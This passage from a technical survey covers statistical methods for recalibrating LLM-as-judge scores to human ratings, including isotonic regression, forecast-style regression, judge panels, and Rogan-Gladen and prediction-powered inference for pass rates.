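Subasic and colleagues made the broadest comparison of these methods. Their four main judges were GPT-5, Kimi K3 and two smaller open models. The five datasets covered summaries, conversations and answers to various instructions, all with human ratings from 1 to 5. They held out 30% of the data for testing. Fourteen of the 17 methods gave a statistically significant improvement over the raw scores.

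The table shows the median results for some of them. The raw values are approximate because they are calculated from the percentage improvements in the paper. The distribution gap is the average distance scores would have to move along the scale to match the distribution of the human ratings.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Distribution gap | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | about 0.77 | about 0.36 | about 42% |
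| Average rating of the nearest labelled scores | 0.52 | 0.31 | 56% |
| Quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |
| Linear regression | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |
| Platt scaling | 0.62 | 0.41 | 55% |
| Median scaling | 0.71 | 0.43 | 45% |

Most methods removed between a fifth and a third of the error. Isotonic regression and Platt scaling reduced the error but made the distribution gap worse because they narrow the spread of scores. Median scaling, the weakest method, stretches scores around the judge's median. Like temperature scaling, it leaves one point fixed, in this case the median, so it can't correct a judge whose typical score is a 3 when people's is a 4.

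Quantile matching came first in the overall ranking, but the measures favour it. It exactly minimises the distribution gap, as the paper notes, and absolute error rewards medians instead of averages. The paper reports neither squared error nor calibration. If the ordinary correlation with human ratings was close to the median rank correlation of 0.494, which correction left unchanged, the squared error of the quantile-matched scores was probably no better than that of a constant prediction. The plots behind these results also use each method's best checkpoint on the test data, which favours methods that update after every label, including this version of quantile matching, over those fitted and tested once.

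The dataset mattered more than the method. On four of the five datasets, most methods came within 5% of a common benchmark error after seeing at most a quarter of the labels, but on BiGGen Bench no method ever came that close. BiGGen Bench has separate grading criteria for each item, so a 3 on one item may mean something quite different from a 3 on another, and a single curve can only average over these differences. Subasic and colleagues recommend fitting a separate map for each criterion where possible.

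Correction also made some smaller judges more competitive with GPT-5 in absolute error, though it didn't improve ranking ability. Averaged over all the methods, it closed 84% of the gap between GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-5, leaving a difference of 0.023. But the gap between Qwen3.5-2b and GPT-5 grew from 0.082 to 0.197, perhaps partly because up to 20% of Qwen3.5-2b's outputs caused processing errors.

### How many reference judgments a map needs

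A simple map needs few labels. In Subasic and colleagues' comparison, fitting methods on the whole pool of labels instead of a tenth of it lowered their error by only 4.3%. Judging by the dataset sizes, that tenth was roughly 60 to 170 labels per map. Two other studies varied the number of labels directly.

| Study | Map | Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* | Linear | 10, 40, 160 | Correlation with people of 0.063, 0.112, 0.144 (uncorrected: 0.136) |
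| Morandi | Linear | 100, 1,500 | Absolute error of 0.356, 0.359 (uncorrected: 0.738) |
| Morandi | Neural flow | 100, 1,500 | Absolute error of 0.340, 0.320 (uncorrected: 0.738) |

The results in the first row are for a fine-tuned Sarvam-M model that scored health answers in three Indian languages on four criteria. Rescaling with a positive slope can't change the correlation within one criterion, but an estimated slope can come out negative and reverse the ranking. With 40 labels, chance would produce a negative slope in roughly one fit out of five if the true correlation were about 0.14, but in fewer than one in a thousand if it were 0.5. The finding that rescaling is unreliable below about 40 labels therefore applies to very weak judges, and a better judge may need fewer.

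Morandi simulated the judge. The reference judgments were GPT-4's ratings of 1,700 answers on a scale of 1 to 5. Morandi created the judge's scores from these ratings by lowering and compressing them, distorting them nonlinearly, raising the scores of some long answers and adding noise. Morandi fitted the linear map with a Bayesian method, starting from a mild assumption that the judge needs little correction and updating it with the labels. The neural flow was a small neural network that moved each score gradually to its corrected value and could fit almost any smooth curve.

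Both maps removed nearly all of the average error with 100 labels. Increasing the number to 1,500 did not improve the linear map, because 100 labels were already enough to fit the best straight line and the remaining error came from the curve in the relationship between judge and reference scores. The flow improved by a further 6%. The linear map reproduced the distribution of the reference ratings better than the flow did with 100 labels, but the flow did better on every measure with 1,500.

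This is limited evidence for neural flows. Morandi deliberately made the relationship between judge scores and reference scores too curved for a straight line to fit, and a real judge's scores may curve less. The flow results also come from a single run, and the linear fit's error had a standard deviation of 0.023 across 50 repetitions. The flow's lead of 0.016 at 100 labels could therefore be chance, though its lead of 0.039 at 1,500 labels is more convincing.

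A standard result about regression explains why extra labels add so little. If a map has k numbers to fit and the calibration set has n independent labels, the expected squared error on new answers is roughly

(1 + k/n) × the error of the best possible map of that shape.

When the curve has two fitted parameters, the excess error is 20% with 10 labels, 5% with 40 and 2% with 100. Another 1,400 labels can remove at most that last 2%. Most of the remaining error comes from variation in the ratings of answers with the same judge score, which no curve based on that score alone can remove.

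About 100 labels for each judge and criterion is a reasonable starting point for a linear map or Platt scaling. Labels for several answers to the same question provide less information than the same number of independent labels. If the errors left after a linear fit still rise and fall with the judge's score, a more flexible curve may be worth the extra labels it needs.

For criteria with few labels, Morandi describes a hierarchical version of the linear map, which pulls each criterion's shift and stretch towards the average over all criteria. This is a sensible way to share data between criteria, but the experiments covered only one criterion, so they didn't test it.

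### When isotonic regression overfits

Isotonic regression can have as many fitted values as there are distinct scores, so it needs more data than Platt scaling, which fits only two numbers. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012) compared the two methods on boosted trees, classifiers that combine many small decision trees, using eight problems and calibration sets of 32 to 8,192 cases. Below about 2,000 cases, Platt scaling had the lower squared error because isotonic regression overfitted. This threshold depends on the shape of the true curve, so it could be lower for an AI judge whose curve is far from S-shaped.

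The problem is clearest at the top of the scale, where isotonic regression gives a corrected score of 1 to every answer above the highest-scoring wrong one, because all of those answers are labeled correct. If 80% of a judge's highest-scoring answers are correct, there are on average 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 such answers. In a calibration set of 100, these four are the top 4% by judge score, and a gate would treat every new answer scoring in that top 4% as certain to be correct. In a set of 2,000, they are only the top 0.2%.

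Coarse scores make overfitting much less likely. A judge that gives whole numbers from 1 to 5 has at most five corrected values, and each is an average over many labels. If the average rating already rises from each score to the next, isotonic regression returns those five averages. This may be why it did reasonably well in Subasic and colleagues' comparison, which used a five-point scale for all scores.

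Its flat stretches also create ties, as with the three answers that received 1/3 in the eight-answer example. The corrected scores no longer show which of the tied answers the judge preferred, and some of that preference may be real rather than noise. A simple remedy is to break ties with the raw score, which leaves the corrected values and their calibration unchanged. Another is to draw a smooth rising curve through selected points of the isotonic fit, a method that *Probability Calibration Trees* (2018) attributes to Jiang and colleagues. The same paper cites evidence that outlying scores can badly distort both isotonic regression and Platt scaling, so extreme scores are worth checking before fitting either.

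### Correcting a medical jury that was too strict

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* shows how a correction works in practice and how it can change the apparent differences between systems. The study used patient records from a large public hospital in Johannesburg to compare ten AI models with each other and with the ward doctors' diagnoses. This required more than 10,000 evaluations, too many for the expert panels, so a jury of three language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1) scored each diagnosis from 1 to 5 on accuracy, the quality of the alternatives considered, clinical reasoning and patient safety.

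For each of 300 patients, a panel of two specialists scored one randomly chosen AI diagnosis on the same scales. The jury was about one point stricter than the panels. The researchers added 30 panel scores of ward diagnoses and fitted a separate isotonic curve for each juror and each of the four scales, 12 curves in all. They tested the curves by repeatedly fitting them on four fifths of the data and checking them on the rest, then used all 330 scores for the final fit. Each juror gave whole-number scores, so a curve had at most five values to estimate.

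The following averages combine accuracy, alternatives and safety, because the ward records did not include the doctors' reasoning.

| Source of the diagnoses | Raw jury score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, the best model | 3.35 | 4.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, the lowest-scoring model | 2.87 | 3.76 |
| Ward doctors, all 300 cases | 2.50 | 3.57 |
| Ward doctors, cases where they and the models disagreed most | 2.39 | 3.50 |

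The paper reports that the variation between the best and worst scores fell from 29% to 13%. These percentages match the difference between the first and last rows' scores divided by the top score, so they include the ward doctors. Among the ten models alone, the gap fell from 14% to 6%.

Part of the change comes from the higher top score. If every score rose by 0.66, the amount that GPT-5.1 gained, the gap between the first and last rows would still be 0.96 points, but it would fall from 29% of the top score to 24%. The rest of the change came from the gap itself shrinking from 0.96 points to 0.51.

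The researchers attribute the narrowing to the ceiling of the scale. The curves raise scores, but no score can exceed 5, so low scores have more room to rise than high ones. Regression toward the mean probably also contributed. The rank correlations between jury and panel scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.68 on the four scales, so the average panel score would rise by less than a point for each one-point increase in the jury score, unless the panel's scores were much more spread out than the jury's. With equal spreads and a correlation of 0.6, a linear regression would shrink a one-point gap to 0.6 points even on a scale with no ceiling.

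The corrected gap may not be the true one, because the curves treat a jury score of 3 the same way whichever model made the diagnosis. If the panels would rate GPT-5.1's diagnoses higher than Claude Opus 4.1's when the jury gave both a 3, the correction makes the two models look too similar. The 300 panel scores covered 23 models, or about 13 scores each, which is too few to check this.

The correction also changed the order of some models that were nearly tied. On a composite that includes clinical reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from third to fifth, though at most 0.03 points separated it from the models that overtook it.

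The correction almost eliminated very low scores. Before it, 10% to 18% of each model's diagnoses had a combined score below 2. Afterwards, at most 2% scored below even 2.5. Because a corrected score is an average over many similar cases, it rarely reaches the bottom of the scale, even if the panels would rate some of those cases as dangerous.

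## Adding predictors and combining judges, as weather forecasters do

A one-score map gives the same correction to every answer with the same judge score, even if one is a sentence long and another fills a page. Weather services usually correct forecasts using many predictors, a method called model output statistics (MOS). Researchers have begun to correct AI judges similarly, by adding other judges' scores or facts about the answer.

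### The regression behind a weather forecast

A MOS equation for the temperature at an airport has the form

ŷ = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here ŷ is the corrected forecast. The predictors x include the physical model's forecasts of temperature, humidity and wind, the latest observations at the airport, and the usual weather for the date. Forecasters typically choose predictors by screening. They start with the one that best explains past observations, then keep adding whichever most reduces the remaining error.

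Weather forecasters fit separate equations for each station, season and lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks), because the weather model's errors differ between them. For example, a model that smooths out a mountain tends to predict temperatures that are too high at the summit and too low in the valley.

An older method, perfect prog, fits the equation to observed predictors instead of forecast ones. Suppose the airport is on average 6 degrees warmer than the air a kilometre above it. Perfect prog estimates this difference from observations and adds it to the model's forecast for the upper air, as if that forecast were perfect. If the model forecasts the upper air 2 degrees too warm, the airport forecast is also 2 degrees too warm. MOS compares the airport's temperature with the forecasts themselves, so it adds only 4 degrees. It also gives the model less weight at long lead times,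 when the model is less accurate. But perfect prog's equations don't depend on the model, whereas MOS equations may need refitting after the model is upgraded.

The same choice exists for judges. A developer could fit a formula that predicts people's overall ratings of answers from their ratings for accuracy, clarity and completeness, and then put the judge's three scores into that formula. This is the perfect prog approach, and it passes on any errors in the judge's scores. The MOS approach is to regress people's overall ratings on the judge's three scores. If the judge's accuracy scores are mostly noise, the regression will give them little weight, however much people care about accuracy.

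### The same regression for a judge

| In a weather forecast | For an AI judge |
|---|---|
| The model's temperature forecast | The judge's overall score |
| Other model outputs | The judge's scores on separate criteria, or its written rationale |
| Recent observations | Recent reference judgments of similar answers |
| Climate | The average reference judgment for this type of prompt |
| One equation per station, season and lead time | One equation per task or rubric |

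The length, style and topic of the answer can also be predictors. A rationale must first be converted into numbers, for example by an embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers.

A correction with several predictors can reorder answers. Suppose people value detail more than the judge does, and the regression gives

corrected score = judge's score + 0.5 × length in hundreds of words.

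A 100-word answer with a score of 7 gets a corrected score of 7.5, while a 400-word answer with a score of 6 gets 8 and now ranks higher. A correction with extra predictors can therefore improve how well the judge ranks answers, which a strictly increasing map of a single score cannot do.

With unlimited reference judgments, an extra predictor would never do harm.

*Claim.* Adding a predictor Z to the predictors X cannot raise the mean squared error of the best possible correction.

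*Proof.* The best prediction of Y from X is E[Y | X], and its error is E[Var(Y | X)]. The law of total variance gives

E[Var(Y | X)] = E[Var(Y | X, Z)] + E[Var(E[Y | X, Z] | X)].

The first term on the right is the error after adding Z, and the second cannot be negative.

In practice, labels are limited. Ten extra predictors add about 10% to the error with 100 labels, by the previous section's rule of thumb for regression, so they must explain more than that to be worthwhile. Using a separate equation for each task also leaves fewer labels to fit each one.

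### Bridge, Quantitative LLM Judges and SAJA

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, present a correction called Bridge. It assumes that each rating comes from an underlying opinion on a continuous scale, which cut-offs divide into the available ratings. The judge's opinion is a distorted version of people's:

Z_judge = β·Z_human + γ₁x₁ + … + γ_d·x_d

The x's are features of the answer, such as its length, and each γ measures how far its feature shifts the judge's ratings away from people's. To fit the model, the researchers first estimate how likely the judge is to give each rating, either from its token probabilities or by asking it 50 times. They convert these probabilities into Z_judge, then use human labels to estimate β, the γ's and people's cut-offs.

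The tests of Bridge used six judges, 20 to 320 labels and two datasets. BigGen Bench has human ratings of single answers, and Chatbot Arena has users' choices between two answers. Averaged over the judges, Bridge improved accuracy, calibration and the probability assigned to people's actual ratings, even without any features. It never did worse than a plain logistic regression on the judge's probabilities, and it did considerably better on BigGen Bench. Adding features brought some further gains, but most of the improvement came without them, which suggests that a developer with few labels should start with the judge's score alone.

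According to the estimated effects of the features, all six judges scored long answers lower than people did, on both datasets. This contradicts the common finding that AI judges favour long answers. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that the results differ because they compared individual answers, while earlier work compared whole systems. A developer therefore can't assume that a length correction should lower the scores of long answers. On Chatbot Arena, the judges also undervalued creative, engaging answers and overvalued bold text.

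Estimating many such effects takes a lot of labels. With a tenth of the BigGen Bench data (fewer than 300 ratings), the researchers detected only 14% of the effects that were significant in the full data. With only 100 labels, choosing one or two features in advance is safer than searching through dozens.

*Quantitative LLM Judges*, by Sahoo and colleagues, also uses the judge's written rationale. It fits a regression that predicts human feedback from the rationale and the judge's original score. Li describes these regressions as lightweight, with versions for both ratings and pairwise preferences. They are much smaller than the judge, so fitting them takes less compute than fine-tuning the judge.

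*SAJA* (Kola, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) has the judge score several criteria on a fixed rubric in a single call. A small model trained on a limited number of human labels then combines the scores. On SummEval, a set of human-rated summaries, the correlation with human ratings was 0.74, compared with 0.60 for a correction based on one score. On pairwise preferences from MT-Bench, the method raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 78% to 86%. A corrected open model with 9 billion parameters reached a correlation of 0.70, while uncorrected GPT-4.1 reached 0.60.

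The extra predictors helped more in SAJA than in Bridge, perhaps because rubric scores contain new information about quality, while length and formatting mainly reveal biases. This explanation is tentative because the two studies used different data and baselines.

### Predictors that reveal which system wrote the answer

A predictor can fit the calibration set well for the wrong reason. Suppose the set contains answers from two systems. One writes 100-word answers that people rate 8 on average, the other writes 400-word answers that people rate 5, and the judge gives every answer a 7. A regression on length will subtract one point for every extra 100 words, even if people don't mind long answers. Length predicts the ratings only because it identifies the system. If a third system writes 400-word answers that deserve an 8, the correction will give them a 5.

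Style, topic and rationale can identify a system in the same way, and recent ratings of its earlier answers do so even more clearly. Forecasters can reasonably use yesterday's temperature to predict today's, but using a system's past ratings would give its new answers credit for its reputation. That could help predict the quality of one answer, but it would bias a comparison between an established system and a new one.

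As a safeguard, the developer can give each system its own constant when fitting the regression, so that the length effect is estimated only from differences between answers by the same system. In the example, each system always writes at the same length, so the developer can't estimate a length effect and should leave length out. The developer can also fit the correction on all systems but one and test it on the one left out. Both checks matter for any correction that uses response length, including Landesberg and Narayan's. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that their estimates are associations and may not be causal.

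### Using disagreement to predict error

Weather services often run a physical model many times from slightly different starting conditions. These runs form an ensemble. When they disagree, the forecast is often less certain. Nonhomogeneous Gaussian regression uses this information by predicting a whole distribution for the observed weather:

Y ~ Normal(mean = a + b·m, variance = c + d·s²)

m is the average of the ensemble and s is its standard deviation. The formula for the mean is an ordinary MOS correction. The formula for the variance lets the uncertainty change from day to day, and the data determine how much the spread matters. If d is zero, the spread gives no information about the error. Researchers at Risk Management Solutions introduced the method in 2004 to value weather derivatives, contracts that pay out according to the weather. They showed that using the spread could give better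 probabilities than applying standard MOS to the ensemble average.

For a panel of judges, m would be the average score and s the disagreement among the judges. Suppose a gate should accept answers that people would rate at least 7, and two answers each have a corrected average of 8. If the predicted standard deviation is 1 for the first answer and 2 for the second, their chances of a rating of at least 7 are 84% and 69%. A gate that requires 80% would accept the first and send the second to a person. These percentages assume a normal distribution, which is only an approximation, especially near the ends of the rating scale.

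When judges give yes/no verdicts, the spread of their votes adds no information beyond the share who vote yes. If that share is p, the variance of the votes is p(1 − p), so recalibrating the share is enough.

Features of the text may also predict when judges will be wrong. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model for each of ten judges to predict whether its score would be close to a human expert's. The inputs included the text's length, readability and topic. For each answer, the system picks the judges with the highest predicted reliability and averages their scores, giving more weight to the more reliable ones. The paper reports a higher rank correlation with human ratings than single judges or fixed juries achieved. But an average of raw scores still needs recalibration, because if every judge scores one point too low, the average will also be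 one point too low.

### When judges make the same mistakes

Disagreement is a poor guide to error if judges tend to be wrong together. Suppose K judges have errors with the same variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of the panel's average error is

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K).

Adding judges to the panel shrinks only the second term. In *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) cite evidence of correlated errors from Guneet Kohli's 2026 paper *Nine judges, two effective votes*, whose title summarizes its finding. In the formula above, a correlation of about 0.44 would make nine judges only as good as two independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be only as good as 2.3 independent ones.

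The spread of the scores doesn't reveal this problem, because an error that all the judges share moves their scores together. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, someone who assumed independent errors would estimate from that spread that the variance of the average error is an eighth of its true value. Nonhomogeneous Gaussian regression can correct this on average by raising c or d, but it can't identify the answers on which the judges agree and are all wrong.

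In the Bridge study, Maia Polo and colleagues found similar biases in all six judges, which they attribute to similar training data and methods. Averaging the judges would therefore keep their common bias against long answers, but a regression on length could remove it. Li found signs of redundancy among 174 reward models and attributes it to a few closely related training recipes. Judges from different developers may have less correlated errors, but anyone using such a panel should check this against reference judgments.

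### Whether to drop weak judges

In theory, a weak judge is worth keeping. The claim about extra predictors also applies to extra judges, so adding a judge can't make an ideal correction worse. Li points out that even a judge that is right only 30% of the time on yes/no questions is useful, because its reversed verdicts are right 70% of the time.

Li tested this idea on four benchmarks of answer pairs, with panels of 38 to 174 judges. Li used half the pairs to weight the judges and fit a beta calibration map, and the other half to test the result by log loss. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label, so lower is better.

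| Benchmark | All judges | Five most accurate judges |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| RewardBench | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| LLMBar | 0.012 | 0.014 |

Li concludes that developers should calibrate the whole panel instead of dropping judges for low accuracy. But the labels in this experiment were probably almost all the same, which would make the comparison meaningless. On JudgeBench, recalibrating a simple majority vote raised its accuracy on the test pairs from 70.4% to 100%. Recalibrating with an increasing map can't reorder the pairs, so accuracy could reach 100% only if the vote share already separated the two labels perfectly or, much more likely, if nearly all the labels were 1.

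The results for isotonic regression support the idea that every label was 1. Its log loss was 0.001 on every benchmark. Always predicting 0.999, the highest probability allowed, would give the same loss if every label were 1. Li attributes the result to overfitting, but memorising the calibration half would not produce near-perfect predictions on the other half. If the labels were all 1, a constant forecast of 0.999 would beat both columns of the table without using any judge. The theoretical argument still holds, but these results are weak evidence that it works in practice.

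Zhu and colleagues compared two ways of combining up to seven judges when labels are limited. The simpler way is to weight each judge or average the verdicts, then calibrate the result. The other is a joint table that records the average reference judgment for every combination of verdicts. The table can represent any relationship between the verdicts and the reference judgment, but seven judges that each choose A, B or a tie can produce 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, and most would have no labels in a typical calibration set.

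The mean squared errors with the largest calibration sets were:

| Dataset | Labels for fitting | Simple methods | Joint table |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 800 | 0.0225 | 0.0251 |
| LLMBar | 300 | 0.1857 | 0.2031 |
| SummEval | 800 | 0.0435 | 0.0454 |
| Arena100K | 400 | 0.2324 | 0.2331 |

The simple methods had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons across all label budgets, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. On Arena100K, which records users' preferences, even the better method barely improved on the error of 0.25 from always predicting 0.5.

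The joint table did much better on artificial data in which the label depended on a six-way interaction between the judges' outputs. With enough labels to cover the combinations, its error fell from 0.224 to 0.061. Real panels showed little sign of such interactions. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a strong single judge and simple combinations, and using a table only if it does better on separate validation labels. They suggest using about a quarter of the labels to choose judges, half to fit the correction and a quarter for validation.

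### Correcting a panel for the order of answers

The effect of answer order on pairwise verdicts varies widely between judges. On JudgeBench, Li found that the share of verdicts that survived a swap ranged from 40% for JudgeLM-7B to 85% for o1-preview. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, correct this order effect before calibrating a panel to human preferences. Their model for judge k comparing systems i and j is

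log-odds that i wins = sₖᵢ − sₖⱼ ± bₖ.

The s terms are the judge's underlying scores for the two systems, and bₖ is its preference for the first answer. The sign before bₖ is plus when system i's answer comes first and minus when system j's does. DIAL finds the ranking that the judges have in common and uses human comparisons to set its scale. It corrects a ranking of whole systems, not the scores of individual answers.

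Relying on the judges' consensus reduces the number of human labels needed. Ranking 20 systems from human comparisons alone requires estimating 19 numbers, while scaling the consensus requires estimating only one. If the consensus is right apart from its scale, this makes the expected excess loss from sampling about 19 times smaller, but otherwise it leaves an error that more human labels can't remove. To address this, an adaptive version of DIAL lets the human comparisons change the consensus itself. It chooses how much to trust the judges by estimating how well each level of trust would predict a human comparison left out of the fit.

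Cai and colleagues tested DIAL with more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges. On Chatbot Arena, the human-only method needed 800 comparisons to produce usable scores in every trial, while DIAL ranked the systems well with fewer. With only 2,000 judge verdicts, adding human labels hardly improved the version with a fixed consensus, but it did improve the adaptive version.

A simpler method did almost as well as adaptive DIAL once there were enough human comparisons. It uses isotonic regression to map the judges' consensus, already corrected for order, to scores estimated from the human comparisons. With all the judge verdicts, its rank correlation with the held-out human ranking stayed within 0.013 of adaptive DIAL's, and it was measurably ahead at 3,200 comparisons. DIAL's main advantage is therefore with fewer human comparisons, which can't on their own provide usable scores for the regression.

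## Correcting pass rates and averages

Many evaluations report a single number, such as the share of a model's answers that pass or its average rating. A developer can correct that number without correcting each score, because only the combined effect of the judge's mistakes matters. If a judge passes ten bad answers and fails ten good ones, the mistakes cancel out and its pass rate is still right.

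High agreement with people doesn't guarantee an accurate pass rate. A judge that agrees with them on 90% of answers can still put the pass rate 10 points too high or too low if all its mistakes go in one direction. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a fairly accurate judge can reverse the ranking of models better than itself. Suppose a judge marks 100 yes/no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and its own answers are right on 80 of them. Models A and B also get those 80 right. Of the other 20, A gets 15 right and B gets 5. The judge marks every right answer to those 20 wrong and every wrong answer right, so it gives A 85 and B 95, when their true scores are 95 and 85.

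### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

Let θ be the true pass rate and p the judge's pass rate. The judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the chance that it passes a good answer, and its specificity, q₀, is the chance that it fails a bad one. The judge passes a share q₁ of the good answers and a share 1 − q₀ of the bad ones, so

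p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ) = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀).

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Take a judge that passes 90% of good answers and fails 70% of bad ones. If it passes 66% of a model's answers, the corrected pass rate is (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.6 = 60%. The judge's error depends on the true rate:

| True pass rate | 20% | 50% | 60% | 75% | 90% |
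|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | 42% | 60% | 66% | 75% | 84% |

This judge overestimates true pass rates below 75% and underestimates those above it. It also shrinks the differences between models. Two models with true pass rates of 50% and 90% are 40 points apart, but the judge's pass rates for them are only 24 points apart. The shrinkage factor is the denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1 = 0.6, which statisticians call Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often.

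Dividing by J undoes the shrinkage, but it also magnifies the sampling error. If the judge has scored n answers and people have labelled m₁ good and m₀ bad ones, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²·q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J².

The next table applies this formula to a true pass rate of 50%, with unlimited judge verdicts and 100 labels of each kind.

| Sensitivity and specificity | J | 95% margin of error |
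|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | ±5 points |
| 80% | 0.6 | ±9 |
| 70% | 0.4 | ±16 |
| 60% | 0.2 | ±34 |

Without any judge, 200 labels on randomly chosen answers would give a margin of ±7 points. Only the most accurate judge in the table improves on that. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must score above about 85% on both for this correction to beat using the labels directly. At 90%, the correction helps when the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena reached the required accuracy, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 were closer. GPT-4.1-mini reached it on AlpacaEval, where judging was easier.

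The correction can make an estimate worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, cites a 2003 result by Matthias Greiner that the corrected rate can have a larger mean squared error than the raw one. In the example above, this happens when the true rate is near 75%, because the raw rate is already accurate at that point and the correction only adds noise.

### Prediction-powered inference

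Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the average directly and doesn't need the judge's error rates. With S for the judge's score and Y for the reference judgment, it starts from the identity

E[Y] = E[S] + E[Y − S].

The estimate is the judge's average score on a large set of answers, plus the average residual Y − S (human score minus judge score) on the labelled ones. Suppose the judge passes 66% of 10,000 answers. On 200 labelled answers, the judge passes 65% and people pass 59%, so the average residual is −6 points and the corrected rate is 60%. The same calculation works for ratings. The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, as long as the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers in the evaluation.

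With N judged answers and n separate labelled ones, the variance is

Var(S)/N + Var(Y − S)/n.

Judge scores are cheap, so N can be large and the second term dominates. If the judge is poor, Var(Y − S) can exceed Var(Y), and averaging the labels alone would be more precise. A tuned version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the judge a weight λ:

average Y on labelled answers + λ × (average S on judged answers − average S on labelled answers).

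The bracket measures whether the labelled sample happened to be easier or harder than the rest, according to the judge. With unlimited judged answers, the variance is Var(Y − λS)/n. The best weight is λ = Cov(Y, S)/Var(S), the slope from regressing Y on S, and it reduces the variance to

(1 − ρ²) · Var(Y)/n,

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the reference judgments. The judge therefore makes n labels as useful as n/(1 − ρ²). With a useless judge, the weight falls to zero and the estimate becomes the average of the labels.

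### Comparing the corrections

For the judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, a true pass rate of 60%, and 200 labels on randomly chosen answers, the formulas give these results with unlimited judge verdicts:

| Method | Average error | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | 6 points too high | 0 |
| Labels alone | 0 | ±6.8 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | About 0 | ±8.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0 | ±5.8 |
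| PPI++ | About 0 | ±5.3 |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples prediction-powered inference has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. Rogan-Gladen uses the labels only to learn the judge's error rates and ignores the share of labelled answers that are good, which is also an estimate of the pass rate. In the paper's simulations, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++ when the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%. Rogan-Gladen estimates were also noticeably biased when only about 20 answers had labels.

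They then tried the methods on Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The judges' J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. Each correction used a tenth of the votes, or 41 to 49 labels. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan-Gladen, which is most of the possible range, and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++. The textbook interval from the 41 to 49 labels alone is about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so the judges seem to have added nothing. Rogan-Gladen did better for Lee and colleagues, who got 95% intervals 0.18 to 0.27 wide on Arena comparisons of older models.

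Correction cannot make an evaluation reliable when the judge is close to chance. Fiedler compared two models on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. For Gemma's answers, J was 0.09. With separate labels for each model, the Rogan-Gladen interval for the difference ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ got the direction right but estimated a lead of 15 points, with an interval that excluded the true value. PPI++ is right on average over random samples, so an unlucky selection of labelled questions may explain part of that error.

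PPI++ is therefore the better default when the labels come from the same set of answers as the reported average. The main reason to use Rogan-Gladen instead is that it can still work under some changes in conditions that bias PPI++. The next section covers these changes.

Both methods extend beyond pass and fail. For a judge with several grades, Lee and colleagues replace sensitivity and specificity with a table showing how often answers that deserve a given grade receive each possible grade from the judge. For numerical scores, Chen and colleagues recommend replacing the judge's score S with a recalibrated score f(S). This gave the narrowest intervals in their simulations when the relationship between the judge's score and the average reference judgment was curved. With a pass/fail judge, recalibration does not improve on PPI++, because a straight line already fits two points exactly.

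A developer who recalibrates the judge before correcting a pass rate or average should fit the recalibration map on some of the labels and calculate the residuals on the others. Isotonic regression preserves the average of its labels, so the residuals on the answers used for fitting always average zero, and an interval based on them will be too narrow.

### How many labels a judge can save

The formula n/(1 − ρ²) shows that there is a limit to how many labels extra judge verdicts can replace. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove that for pass/fail verdicts, no other unbiased method that uses only the verdicts and a random sample of labels can do better. They also show that the verdicts reduce the number of labels needed only by a small amount when the judge is no better at its task than the model it grades.

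If the judge's agreement rate with the reference judgments is no higher than the model's true pass rate, then ρ² ≤ 1/2, so the judge can at most double the effective number of labels.

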